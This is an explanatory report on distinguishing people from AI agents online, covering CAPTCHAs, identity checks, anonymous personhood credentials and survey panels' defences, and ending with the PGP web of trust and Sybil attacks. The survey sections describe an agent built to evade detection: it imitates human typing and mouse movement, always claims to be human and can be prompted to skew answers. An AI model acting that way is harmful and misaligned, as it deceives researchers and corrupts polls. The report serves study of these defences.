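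So v3 is a one-shot check whose result depends largely on a track record. It separates established accounts from unestablished ones, so an agent with an established account passes as human. The same account also worked for different agents, so an attacker can establish one account and reuse it for repeated attempts. An agent drove every session in this experiment, so it doesn't show how a real person with a new account would have scored.

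Cloudflare's Turnstile, another check without a puzzle, depended more on how the clicks reached the page. It blocked one agent in every browser, apparently because that agent clicked without moving the mouse. It let the other three through in ordinary Chrome, whether or not the account had a history.

### Identity documents and live faces

In a remote identity check, an applicant photographs a passport or identity card and then films their own face, often while turning their head. Software judges whether the document is genuine, whether the two faces match and whether a living person is in front of the camera. If all three judgments are right, a pass shows that the document's owner was there.

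A faker can show the camera a mask or a screen, or bypass the camera and feed generated video straight into the connection. In its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, the US government asks providers to guard against both forged media and injected video. Whether a check catches a fake can change whenever forgery or detection software improves, so a check that was sound last year may not be sound now. A signed chip inside a passport gives better protection against forged documents, but it does not protect against a forged face.

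An agent can also hire a person instead of forging anything. *Clear Human Web* cites Mehta's study of a marketplace where AI agents offer people paid tasks, including credential fraud and help getting past authentication, at a median price of $25. At that price, hiring one person costs 5,000 times as much as the most expensive solved CAPTCHA. The check has therefore made fraud expensive, but the person hired to pass it is real and holds a genuine document.

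### Biometric enrolment

Matching a face to a passport means comparing two images, but finding out whether someone has enrolled before is much more demanding because it means comparing them with everyone already enrolled. With 18 million people enrolled, a false match rate of one in a million per comparison would produce about 18 false matches for each newcomer. To wrongly turn away fewer than 1% of newcomers, the rate would have to be below about one in 1.8 billion. Irises vary more from person to person than faces do, which is the usual argument for scanning them.

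World, a private project, uses a purpose-built device to scan irises. *Clear Human Web* reports that World had verified about 18 million people by its own count as of March 2026. An AI agent has no iris to scan, and because the operator controls the camera, injecting a false image is harder than it is through an applicant's phone. The drawbacks are that the system relies on a bodily trait nobody can change and that everyone depends on one company's enrolment.

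Verifying people without biometrics has gone badly at least once. Idena, an online network, had its members take a test at the same time so that nobody could take it twice. *Clear Human Web* reports that Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman found the network had split into hidden pools, and that the people running most of these pools used members' keys, at best paying them a fee. In May 2022, 23 entities held roughly two-fifths of all accounts, possibly more. The members were human, but many no longer controlled the accounts they had qualified for.

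### How a personhood credential works

In 2024, Adler and colleagues described the personhood credential, an anonymous proof of being a distinct person. An applicant can enrol with World's scan or identity documents, for example. The issuer checks that the applicant is a person and hasn't enrolled before. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer signs a credential tied to it.

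When a website later asks for proof, the phone answers with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The proof shows that the phone holds a valid credential from an accepted issuer, but doesn't reveal the holder's name or which credential it is.

Something must still stop the holder from opening fifty accounts. The phone therefore also sends a code, usually called a nullifier, which it calculates from the secret number and the website's name:

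code = H(secret, website)

H is a one-way function, so nobody can work out the secret from the code. The same person always produces the same code on the same website, which makes a second registration immediately detectable. Their code on another website is different, so the codes don't reveal that the two sites share a visitor. The zero-knowledge proof must also show that the phone calculated the code correctly, because otherwise the holder could make one up.

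*Clear Human Web* proposes a version that could run on the digital identity wallets that European Union countries must offer residents by the end of 2026. These wallets can't yet do everything the scheme above needs, so the proposal uses tokens. Once per period, called an epoch, a person's wallet shows a state-issued identity credential to an issuer, which signs a fixed number of tokens, *k*, without seeing them. The browser spends one token per visit, and the website rejects any token it has already received.

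The issuer uses a blind signature to sign a token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, the issuer publishes 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the 27th power and taking the remainder after division by 55. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it and again taking the remainder after division by 55, which gives back the original number.

A browser picks 7 as its token and needs it signed. It chooses a random disguise, 4, cubes it to get 64, and multiplies by 7 to get 448, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 55. The issuer signs 8 and returns 2. To remove the disguise, the browser divides by 4, which in this arithmetic means multiplying by 14, because 4 × 14 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1. The result, 28, is a valid signature on 7 because 28 cubed is 21,952, which leaves a remainder of 7.

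The issuer has seen only 8 and 2, and the website sees only 7 and 28. A different token with another disguise would also have reached the issuer as 8, so the two can't match these pairs even if they share their records. Real systems use the same method with numbers hundreds of digits long, and they scramble the token first.

The number of visitors one person can pose as on a site in one epoch is at most the sum of the *k* values of all the issuers the site accepts. If it accepts three issuers that each hand out 30 tokens, the limit is 90. This assumes that every issuer is honest and that a person can enrol with each only once. Today's wallets allow repeat enrolment, because they identify a person to the issuer by a pseudonym that the person can delete and replace. The person can then show the same credential again and get another *k* tokens.

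PACT, which Mozilla announced in June 2026, builds anonymous credentials into the browser itself. It starts from a scarce relationship, such as a subscription, rather than an iris scan or identity document, but it can't show that its holder is one distinct person. *Clear Human Web*, which proposes a rival design, argues that PACT's code depends on the credential and the epoch but not on the website, so it either lets sites recognise the same visitor or restricts the visitor to one site per epoch. PACT's protocols are still early drafts.

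### After enrolment

Everything above works only if the person who enrolled is still the one using the credential. The holder may have lent the phone to a brother, sold access to it, or given the credential to an AI agent that now does the browsing. The cryptographic check would still pass in each case. *Clear Human Web* openly accepts this and lists a person's right to let a program use their tokens among its goals. That may suit a news site that wants to shut out unattended crawlers, but it would not suit a polling firm.

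One defense of these credentials is to make them expire and require repeated authentication, as Adler and colleagues proposed. *Clear Human Web* builds in a form of both. The issuer changes its signing key each epoch, so old tokens stop working and users must present the wallet again to get new ones. A thief who copies a batch of tokens can therefore use them for one epoch at most. This does much less against a willing seller, who can present the wallet again on request. Even a new face scan every month would take the seller only a minute each time.

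Rate limits do more against sellers, but only if the limit is low. If each person gets one visit, someone who wants to appear as 1,000 visitors on one site and pays each accomplice $25 per epoch needs 1,000 accomplices, at a cost of $25,000. If each person gets 300 tokens, four accomplices are enough, and the cost is $100. The current proposal needs a high limit, *k*, because each visit to any site uses a token and ordinary readers visit many sites. Wallets also let users replace their pseudonyms, so a single accomplice could fetch all four batches.

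Researchers have also designed credentials that are risky for their owners to sell. In one design, using a token more than a set number of times in the same place reveals its owner. In another, anyone who rents a credential can steal the secret behind it, so selling access even once puts the whole credential at risk. Neither design is part of any standard yet.

### Privacy

Despite these weaknesses, the main argument for credentials is that they spare honest people from having to build up a browsing history or show documents to every website. A check like reCAPTCHA v3 favors a browser that has stayed signed in to one company for a long time and accumulated cookies and browsing history. People who clear their cookies, or use the anonymity network Tor to hide their address, give up what the check looks for, and *Clear Human Web* notes that websites challenge Tor users most often. Showing documents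 to every website is worse. In American states that require age checks, one provider serves more than 60% of the sites that perform them, and it often asks for a face photo, a government identity document and the site the person is visiting.

With blind tokens, a website learns only that someone with a valid credential vouches for the visit. The protocol doesn't reveal whether two visits came from the same person, though the network address can still link them. If the browser fetched new tokens and spent one immediately, an issuer working with the website could also guess from the timing who made the visit, so the browser fetches tokens in advance.

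Under this design, a state that runs an issuer knows who holds tokens and how often they collect more, but not what they read. It can also cut a person off by revoking their identity credential. People without such a credential can't take part, including residents of countries outside the scheme and people without a suitable phone.

The privacy also makes it harder for websites to keep out abusive visitors. In the token version, someone who posts abuse can return with another token, and the site can't recognise them. The issuer could refuse to give that person more tokens, but it never sees what they did. A code that is fixed for each person on each site would let the site keep a record of its own visitors and ban abusers, while other sites still couldn't recognise them. This is close to the once-in-a-lifetime name that Friedman and Resnick wanted, and it would give a one-person limit of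 *k* = 1. The European wallets have to offer a pseudonym for each site, but their current design doesn't limit a person to one per site.

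## Do long-running survey panels keep AI respondents out?

Survey panel firms already allow each person only one account, often after an identity check, and can close the account if the answers look wrong.

The stricter panels currently seem to keep out nearly all AI agents that take surveys autonomously. But each audit supporting this covered only one survey, and nobody appears to have tested whether a well-made agent could join a panel and stay on it. Panels are much worse at detecting real members who use a chatbot to write some of their answers.

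### An agent built to take surveys

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built the agent with the 99.8% pass rate and describes it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). One part of the program reads the survey page, transcribes any video and passes each question to OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model that newer ones now far surpass. The model answers as an invented person with an age, gender, race, education, income, home state and political party, and it keeps track of its earlier answers. Before entering an answer, the program waits about as long as someone with that education would need to read the question. It then moves the mouse along a humanlike path and types with occasional mistakes.

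A single prompt of about 500 words tells the model how to behave and gives no hints about particular questions. Westwood adjusted the prompt using two groups of questions, left it unchanged for everything else, and ran each main test 300 times with a new invented person each time.

The agent made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at 20 attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who aren't reading. It never claimed to have visited the moon or to live in a town that doesn't exist. It declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for software but too hard for most people, such as writing a FORTRAN program or quoting the US Constitution word for word. When told to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time.

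The invented people were also consistent. Richer ones paid higher rent, and those over 65 had about three children but spent no time at children's sports matches. The agent's clearest slip was naming 74.8% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical respondent.

Westwood estimates that a typical survey costs the AI agent's operator about $0.05 to complete and pays perhaps $1.50, so cheating for money could be profitable. Cheating for political ends would need only one more sentence in the prompt. When he told the agent never to answer negatively about China, the share of answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%.

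Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated that 10 to 52 fake answers would have changed which candidate was ahead. Pushing the new lead outside the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 fake answers. For example, a two-point lead among 1,599 people is about 32 people, so 33 extra answers for the trailing candidate would reverse it.

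Those answers have to get into the poll first, as Westwood acknowledges. Suppose a panel has 200,000 members, invites 1,600 of them at random, and all of them reply. Each account has a 1 in 125 chance of an invitation, so placing 33 fake answers takes about 4,100 fake accounts. At the earlier budget's figure of roughly $200 a year per account, they would cost more than $800,000 a year. If only half the humans reply but the agents always do, the firm has to invite about 3,200 members, and about 2,100 fake accounts are enough. On a site where members choose surveys from a list, 33 quickly made accounts might be enough.

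### What the experiment left out

Westwood did not enrol his agent in a panel. To save time, he generated most of the answers by putting the questions straight to the model, without the slower software that imitates reading, mouse movement and typing, though he did show the whole process working on an example survey. The 99.8% therefore measures the quality of the answers and is not evidence that the agent's behaviour on the page would get past a panel's monitoring.

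Each invented person also existed for one run only. None had to come back a week later and give the same number of children.

A longer record could help or hurt such an agent, depending on what the panel looks for. Suppose an account takes 20 surveys a month, each with five attention checks, for a total of 1,200 checks a year. The agent, which fails 1 check in 600, would fail about two of them, while a person who passes 95% would fail 60. A panel that closes accounts only for failing too many checks would close the person's account before the agent's.

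A panel that also looks for accounts with too few mistakes could spot the agent quickly. If mistakes are independent, the agent has about an 85% chance of a perfect score on its first 100 checks, while a person who passes 95% of checks has a 0.6% chance. But a very careful person who passes 99% of checks has a 37% chance of a perfect score, so the panel would also flag some of its best members. The operator could also instruct the agent to make occasional mistakes, a countermeasure that also threatens Panizza and colleagues' proposal to test for human errors.

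Panel firms rely on much more than attention checks. Verasight, an American firm, says that to operate in its panel, an agent would need a verified mobile number with a major US carrier and personal details that match public records, such as voter registration. It would also have to take surveys from the place where it registered, keep its household facts consistent between surveys, and avoid every quality flag. Software with a saved life story can keep household facts consistent better than a forgetful person can, but the phone number and voter record are harder to supply because they belong to real people.

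CloudResearch, another firm, asks members of its Connect panel for a government identity document and a matching selfie. It concedes that an agent could get in with a stolen identity or a compromised account, but argues that this is much harder to do in bulk.

### The reply to Westwood

In *Reply to Westwood*, the survey researchers Rothschild, Barari, Buskirk, Gordon and Hillygus (2026) make the case for account histories. They submitted it in February 2026 as a letter to *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, and posted it online after the journal rejected it in May. They disclose in the letter that Gordon works for Prolific, a large survey platform, and that Rothschild used to advise it.

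They say Westwood conflates three uses of AI. A person may ask a chatbot for help with some answers, or give an agent a survey link and have it complete the whole survey. An agent may also operate inside a panel with no human involved, keeping up an account and taking one survey after another. Westwood showed that an agent can complete a survey it is given. They argue that his warning about polls depends on an agent being able to take part repeatedly without being detected, which he never tested. Firms such as Prolific and CloudResearch keep lasting identities for their members, along with device records and profiles of past behaviour, and look for odd patterns across the whole membership.

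Gordon argues in *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution* that survey fraud is profitable only in bulk, and that a panel makes bulk fraud difficult if it allows one account per person and limits the supply of surveys. A cheat who gets caught also loses the account and any unpaid earnings.

The distinction between passing a survey and lasting in a panel is sound, whoever makes it. The letter's claim that panels would catch an agent that stays depends on how good their monitoring is, and the letter gives no measurements of that. The argument also has a gap, because an agent doesn't always need to build a credible history itself. A real member who has been on the panel for three years can give an agent their survey links, and the agent then answers under that member's genuine history.

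Westwood published the code that generates and analyses the answers, but withheld the scripts that enter them into a survey site, to prevent misuse. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that he withheld his code, which is only partly right. Other researchers can repeat his attention-check results, but they can't test the scripts that would have to fool a panel's checks on typing and mouse movement.

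The two sides are closer on remedies than their dispute suggests. Westwood recommends "deeply vetted, longitudinally-managed panels" for research that needs reliable data. He also recommends address-based sampling, in which researchers choose home addresses at random and write to the residents, so an agent cannot volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* (2026) similarly argues that AI is a greater threat where it can opt in to a sample than where researchers identify each participant beforehand, though those participants may still use AI.

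Westwood wants researchers to treat a panel as high-risk unless it discloses the following:

- how often it checks members' identity and engagement again after they join, and how
- how many surveys it lets a member take per day or week
- how many surveys each member has completed in the last 1, 7 and 30 days
- how many quality and attention checks each member has passed or failed, and whether anyone has reported the member for using AI
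- whether members start surveys from the place where they registered, and whether they hide their location with a VPN

Most of these are parts of a track record. A researcher who had them could judge a member's history directly instead of taking the firm's word for it, as she usually has to today.

### How odd answers can mislead

Some researchers think agents are already taking part in online studies. *Will online behavioral research follow the fate of online survey research?* (Van der Stigchel, Strauch and colleagues, 2026) describes a reaction-time experiment with 39 participants from Prolific. Several had reaction times that looked like simulated data. Human reaction times usually have a long tail of slow responses, and each tends to be similar to the one before it, but theirs showed little of either pattern.

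Chetverikov reanalysed the data for *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), compared them with timings from a similar task done offline, and concluded that the suspicion of bots was unfounded. Van der Stigchel and colleagues accepted that their markers could not establish that bots were present. Their *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) instead presents videos of bots built by prompting alone completing three typical experiments.

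Westwood and Samuel Frederick had meanwhile answered the original letter in *PNAS* with an audit of one platform. They treated typing speed and pasting as signs of AI use, and called the contamination real and substantial. Rothschild and colleagues object that Westwood and Frederick did not publish their questionnaire or their sampling and analysis methods. They also see no sign that the audit used the known ways of discouraging AI use, so they think the rate it found is probably higher than a typical researcher would see.

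Both disputes turn on the same missing number, which is how often verified people give such responses.

### What audits of live panels found

Gordon and his colleagues posted the first large comparison, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, in April 2026. They recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, using more than one recruitment method on some of them. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 providers, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. The paper's revised abstract gives a range of 11% to 16% for MTurk.

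The flagged answers were poor and inconsistent, but when the team ran real chatbots through the same survey, the chatbots beat the humans on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore thinks the detector mostly caught the crude scripted bots that have troubled online surveys for decades.

In a trial, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But the AI surveys came from only five agents, each of which took the survey 25 times, and one of the five was Prolific's own. The result is therefore weak evidence that the detector would catch an agent designed to evade it. Zero false alarms in 124 human surveys is also compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 2.4%, which would produce about 115 false alarms in 4,800 honest responses. Outside MTurk, the detector flagged fewer than 48 responses, so all of them may have been false alarms.

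Westwood told Retraction Watch that he had declined an invitation to join the study. He pointed out that Prolific, which paid for it, has a financial stake in the result, and that outsiders can't verify the findings because the firm has not let them examine the detector. Gordon has publicly invited him to run his agent against Prolific's checks, which would be a useful test, but neither side seems to have published one. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, promises customers twice the cost of any response in which an agent is detected, but the firm pays nothing for agents that go undetected.

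The study also recruited people with high approval ratings, meaning earlier researchers had accepted most of their work. Its low figures therefore describe accounts with good records. Without knowing how many agents are among newer or worse-rated accounts, we can't tell whether the records kept agents out.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) supplied the human baseline that earlier work lacked. The university researchers gave 211 people, in person, a survey containing 12 detection tests. They kept the five tests that fewer than 2% of those people and more than 40% of ordinary commercial agents failed. One examines typing for unusual speed, regularity or pasting. Another sets tasks that are easy for software but too hard for people. Two use transparent text, which software reads but people can't see, to tell the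 respondent to give an unlikely answer. The fifth is Google's reCAPTCHA v3. The researchers counted anyone who failed at least one of the five as possible AI.

| Where the respondents came from | Number | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
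| Qualtrics panel | 102 | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 100 | 41.0% |

Prolific's failure rate is not statistically distinguishable from the in-person rate. If the tests caught every agent, and people at home failed as often as people tested in person, about 3.7% of Prolific respondents and 8.6% of CloudResearch Connect respondents would be agents. These are probably overestimates, because people at home look things up and paste text, and either can make them fail a test. Gordon's figures are lower partly because his main detector checks the software environment the survey runs in, which pasting in an answer wouldn't change.

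The tests might have missed better agents, so Zhang and colleagues tried to build some. They gave commercial agents a strengthened version of Westwood's prompt and asked independent experts to design six more agents without seeing the survey. The tests caught every one of these agents that worked without human help. Another designer, who knew all the tests and could practise on them, built an agent that was never caught, though the designer did not try to beat reCAPTCHA. That agent took 22.5 minutes to complete a survey that people finished in about eight, and it cost $6.23 to run when the survey paid $1.

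That cost is more than a hundred times Westwood's five cents, probably because this agent had to operate a browser and evade several tests at once. Both figures may soon be out of date. The experiment also used Westwood's prompt without his private scripts for typing and mouse movement, so his complete agent has not been tried against the five tests, of which the typing test was the most effective.

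Adding tests generally caught more respondents on every platform. Consistent with this, Mercer (2026) concludes in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, written for the Pew Research Center, that no single method reliably finds bogus respondents, though removing them usually improves the data from polls of volunteers.

Robinson reports in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch has since detected fully autonomous agents trying to complete surveys on its platforms, after months of finding none. They made up less than 0.1% of traffic. Most were easy to catch, but a handful were sophisticated and expensive. The count includes only the agents that CloudResearch recognised, and the firm sells detection software. Robinson does not report how old the accounts were, which would have shown whether the agents had got past the stage of joining.

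### Members who hand over the work

Real panel members who have an AI answer their surveys may be more common than agents with invented identities. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, attribute survey agents to ordinary participants who want the small payment without answering the questions themselves.

The best evidence on how often members use AI on studies comes from their own chat histories. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (Guntuku, 2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by weekly users to their records on a research platform, covering 712,930 submissions over more than three years. The histories showed that 68% of these workers had used AI on a study at least once, while one in eight admitted doing so in a separate survey of 2,500 workers on the platform.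 But the workers who donated histories used AI in only 1% of their submissions, with no detectable rise over time, and 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

The 1% leaves out help from other chatbots. It probably also overstates how much the average member uses ChatGPT, because everyone in the group was a weekly user. Either way, the share is small, and most surveys on that platform are at little risk.

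A panel member's approval rating contains almost no information about AI use, because researchers almost always paid for AI-assisted work, even when their instructions prohibited AI, and approved it about as often as unassisted work. Stricter reviewing would help little, because the rating averages over everything a member has done. If a member made 1,000 submissions, 10 of them with AI, and researchers rejected only those 10, the rating would be 99%, still above the 98% minimum that many studies set. The platform's AI detector covers only free text, and half of the assisted submissions involved questions with a limited set of answers.

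The meaning of an approval rating also varies across platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey to people on Prolific and MTurk in the summer of 2025. Both groups needed an approval rate above 98%, and MTurk workers also needed at least 100 approved jobs. The researchers suspected AI help when someone repeatedly pasted in outside text or admitted using AI, and they flagged 8% of the Prolific respondents (four people) and 83.7% of the MTurk respondents. About 41% of the MTurk respondents also had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

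Four people is a small number, and the method can wrongly flag someone who merely drafts answers in another program. But the gap between the platforms is far too large for such errors to explain. The same rating filter worked acceptably on one site and failed on MTurk, presumably because customers there had been approving almost anything. Amazon stopped accepting new MTurk customers at the end of July 2026.

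Pasting alone is a poor sign of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) reports that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. Xu and Malkin saw at least one such event in 30.7% of their responses and considered a single event weak evidence, so the 45% is better read as an upper limit on AI use.

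Xu and Malkin found no sign that participants had used browser agents, which were not yet widely available. In February 2026 they tested three such agents, running each 90 times. Google's Gemini refused every time because the consent form asked for real human answers. Anthropic's Claude finished 35 surveys and Perplexity's agent finished 28, and in almost all of those the agent said it was an AI when the survey asked. Asking the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish.

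For now, a simple question about AI use can stop a lazy member who hands the survey to an off-the-shelf assistant. But this protection comes from the companies that train the models, and the panel can't control it. Westwood's agent always claimed to be human. CloudResearch's *The Bot Olympics* (2026) recounts that Leib Litman, a co-founder of the company, later needed only one request to get a Claude product to complete a survey as a 35-year-old Latina from Texas.

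### Accounts for sale

A member can also sell the account. Litman found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs, along with groups that traded tips on getting into surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*.

The discovery came from studies between 2018 and 2023 of MTurk accounts that many researchers had taken for bots. Litman's team showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English, such as an eggplant, which Indians call a brinjal. Of the respondents with a history of giving poor data, 96% used the Indian name. Video interviews confirmed that people were behind the accounts, and many spoke little English.

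The record was useful in that case because poor answers built up under each account, and researchers who looked at them could tell which accounts to avoid. A buyer who uses a language model leaves no such record of poor answers, because the model writes fluent English and keeps its facts consistent. Westwood told the Association for Psychological Science that people who sell accounts overseas could have tools that are almost impossible to detect.

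A clean history also makes an account worth buying. By the earlier estimate, someone who buys a year-old account saves about $200 in upkeep and, more importantly, a year of waiting. The panel can still notice a new device, location or typing rhythm when an account changes hands, but members who keep their accounts also buy new laptops and move house. Asking for a new selfie would expose the buyer only if the seller had stopped cooperating. Litman's evidence concerns MTurk, and there seem to be no published figures on how often members of stricter panels sell their accounts.

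### The test nobody has run

Litman compares Westwood's experiment to taking money from a piggy bank, and getting an agent into a survey on a working platform to robbing a bank vault. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to get an agent into such a survey with the platform's permission, although Rothschild and colleagues call for such research.

CloudResearch's Bot Olympics is the closest thing to a test of this. It offers $50,000 to anyone whose agent gets past the detectors. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology mixes 500 verified people and 500 agent runs into a live survey, keeps the record of which is which, and scores each detector on the agents it catches and the people it wrongly flags. In the spring of 2026 CloudResearch expected the first results within weeks. In July the firm's Reuben Paris still described round one as under way, and *The Bot Olympics* (Paris,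 2026) gave no scores. The competition's own page is still marked "Coming Soon", with full details to follow.

Results would be welcome, but they would not answer the question about panels, because the agents take one survey and never have to join a panel. An unclaimed prize would probably not be the strong evidence against the existence of undetectable agents that CloudResearch argues it would be, because anyone who had such agents would do better to keep quiet. At a profit of $1.45 per survey, the margin Westwood's figures imply, 500 accounts taking 20 surveys a month would earn $50,000 in about three and a half months.

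A proper test would need a panel firm that agrees to let agents in without telling its fraud staff which accounts the agents run. Some agents would apply with invented identities, to see how many pass the entrance checks. Others would take over accounts from consenting members who had joined with their own documents and answered surveys honestly for several months. A matched group of ordinary members would show how many honest accounts the firm closes over the same period. Researchers would log costs, earnings and the date each account closed, for perhaps a year, and the firm would remove the agents' answers before delivering data to clients.

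The dates on which the firm closed the agents' accounts would be the most informative result. If the firm had an independent 2% chance of catching an agent in each survey, then at 20 surveys a month about two-thirds of the agents would survive the first month and only about 9% would last six. Even mediocre monitoring would then remove nearly all the agents within a year. But if the monitoring could detect some designs and not others, the firm would close many accounts in the first weeks and then hardly any. The agents still there after a month would probably be there after a year, with excellent records.

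## Can trusted people vouch for strangers?

If a survey firm can't tell a patient agent from a careful member by their answers, it could ask someone who has met the member, much as landlords and employers call references. The best-known attempt to do this online began with an encryption program in the 1990s. Few people outside technical communities adopted it, but newer systems reuse its basic idea, including some for AI agents that pay one another.

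### What signing a key means

Philip Zimmermann released the program Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 so that ordinary people could encrypt their email. Each user has two linked keys. Anyone can use the public key to scramble a message, but only the holder of the secret key can read the result. This fails if an eavesdropper publishes her own key under the name "Joe". She can then read messages meant for Joe that were encrypted with it, and nothing about the key shows that it isn't his.

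PGP lets Joe's acquaintances sign his key. By signing, an acquaintance asserts that she has checked that the key belongs to Joe, not that he is honest or pays his debts. She might phone Joe, whose voice she knows, and have him read out the key's fingerprint, a short code computed from the key. Zimmermann (1994), in *PGP User's Guide, Volume I*, credits the cryptographer Whit Diffie with the idea of such "introducers".

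The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* distinguishes validity from trust. Validity is how sure you are that a key belongs to the person named on it. Trust is how far you rely on that person to check other people's keys, and you have to set it yourself for each key. A new key becomes valid once it is signed by one person you trust fully or three you trust marginally. You can be certain that a key is your cousin's and still give him no trust if he signs any key people show him.

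Suppose you want to write to Joe, whom you have never met. You signed Ann's key, she signed Bill's, Bill signed Cath's, Cath signed Dan's, and Dan signed Joe's. According to the Nakamoto Institute's *PGP Web of Trust Misconceptions*, this chain counts only if you know and trust all four people in the middle. PGP doesn't automatically trust friends of friends. GnuPG, a free program that does the same job as PGP, also ignores chains longer than five steps by default. If each of the four people independently checked the next person's key correctly 95% of the time, all four checks would be correct about 81% of the time.

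Extra signers help only if they make separate mistakes. If three people each accept a false key one time in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three will accept it one time in a thousand. But an impostor who shows the same forged passport to all three at a key-signing party may well fool them all.

Each signature is a one-shot check. It records that the signer was satisfied on one day about who held a key, and it can't show who holds that key a year later. You believe the signature because of the signer's track record, the years in which you have seen how careful she is. So the web of trust uses track records to decide whose one-shot checks to accept. A thief who steals the signer's secret key can exploit her track record by signing other keys in her name until she revokes her own.

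### Why few people used it

GnuPG's *Building your web of trust* calls building one daunting, because your correspondents have to use GnuPG and enough of them have to have signed one another's keys. It describes these as social problems, not technical ones. GnuPG's wiki adds that most people don't want to keep track of whom they trust to sign keys. If they don't, GnuPG accepts only keys they have signed themselves, so the web is effectively useless to them.

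A guide for Linux kernel maintainers says that very few people understand how the web of trust works. The guide, in the copy hosted by Ac6, recommends combining it with "trust on first use", in which the program remembers the first key it sees for a person and asks what to do if a different one turns up. You can then tell that you are dealing with the same party as before, but not that the first key belonged to the right person.

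The kernel project still uses chains of signatures. The guide tells maintainers to look for paths from the key of Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, to an unfamiliar developer's key, and to treat a few decent paths as a pretty good sign. This works partly because everyone on the project accepts Torvalds as the starting point. Two strangers exchanging email usually have no such person in common.

### Why vouches alone don't stop Sybil attacks

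PGP's signers were supposed to know the people they signed for. A network of strangers can't safely replace that knowledge by accepting any newcomer whom enough existing members vouch for. Douceur, who names PGP's web as the model for this idea, shows that without a central authority, or unrealistic assumptions about an attacker's resources, one party can always pose as many members.

He argues that two strangers can directly prove they are two only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone. For example, a network could make every account solve a hard computing puzzle in a limited time. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member's machine, so an attacker with 500 times that machine's power can pass as 500 members. The network also has to test everyone at once, because otherwise a single machine can solve the puzzle for one account after another, without limit.

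Storage is a partial exception. The network can give each account a large file to store and repeatedly request random pieces of it, so an attacker who passed at first may fail later. This turns a one-shot check into something like a track record, but the files have to fill most of each member's disk.

Vouching makes it easier to get fake accounts accepted. Suppose the network accepts anyone with three vouches. Three dishonest members can then vouch for as many fake accounts as they like. A single attacker with four times the weakest member's resources can do the same, since that is enough to get three accounts in to do the vouching. If 300 honest members test newcomers at different times, even an attacker with the weakest machine can show a different name to each group of three and get 100 names accepted.

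Douceur's proof covers strangers who know each other only through messages. He notes that establishing people's identities online generally depends on some direct meeting in person, which his model leaves out. Someone who vouches for Joe after eating lunch with him has evidence that no puzzle could supply. The authority vouching for identities can also be easy to overlook. For example, a system that identifies machines by their internet address relies on whoever assigns the addresses.

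### Why it matters where you start

Some networks try to find fake accounts by looking at the pattern of vouches. Google's PageRank scores a web page by the links it receives, giving more weight to links from high-scoring pages. The same calculation can also score people who vouch for one another. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule of this kind can resist Sybil attacks. Traupman explains that a rule is symmetric if relabeling the accounts doesn't change the scores, so only the pattern of links matters.

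An attacker can beat such a rule by copying the entire network. Suppose the network has 200 members and the most respected is Ruth. The attacker creates 200 fake accounts and links them to one another exactly as the real members are linked. The fake Ruth then has the same position among the fake accounts as the real Ruth has among the real members, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score. Only trivial rules avoid this, such as giving everyone the same score, and they are useless. *Network Economics*, a set of lecture slides by Loiseau (2016), gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which no symmetric rule keeps its ranking safe from an attacker who adds just one account.

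You can tell the two networks apart if you know someone in the real one. A rule that measures trust outward from you, or from a few members chosen in advance, isn't symmetric, and Cheng and Friedman found conditions under which such rules resist Sybil attacks. The drawback is that there is no longer a single public score, so an account may rate highly for you and have no standing with a stranger in another country.

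### A worked example

Maximum flow is one way to measure trust from a starting point. Treat each vouch as a pipe with a limited capacity, and ask how much water you could send from yourself to a given account without overfilling any pipe. Suppose these are the pipes:

| From | To | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| You | Ann | 10 |
| You | Ben | 6 |
| Ann | Dev | 4 |
| Ben | Dev | 5 |
| Ben | Mallory | 3 |
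| Mallory | each of her 100 fake accounts | 1,000 |
| Each fake account | every other fake account | 1,000 |

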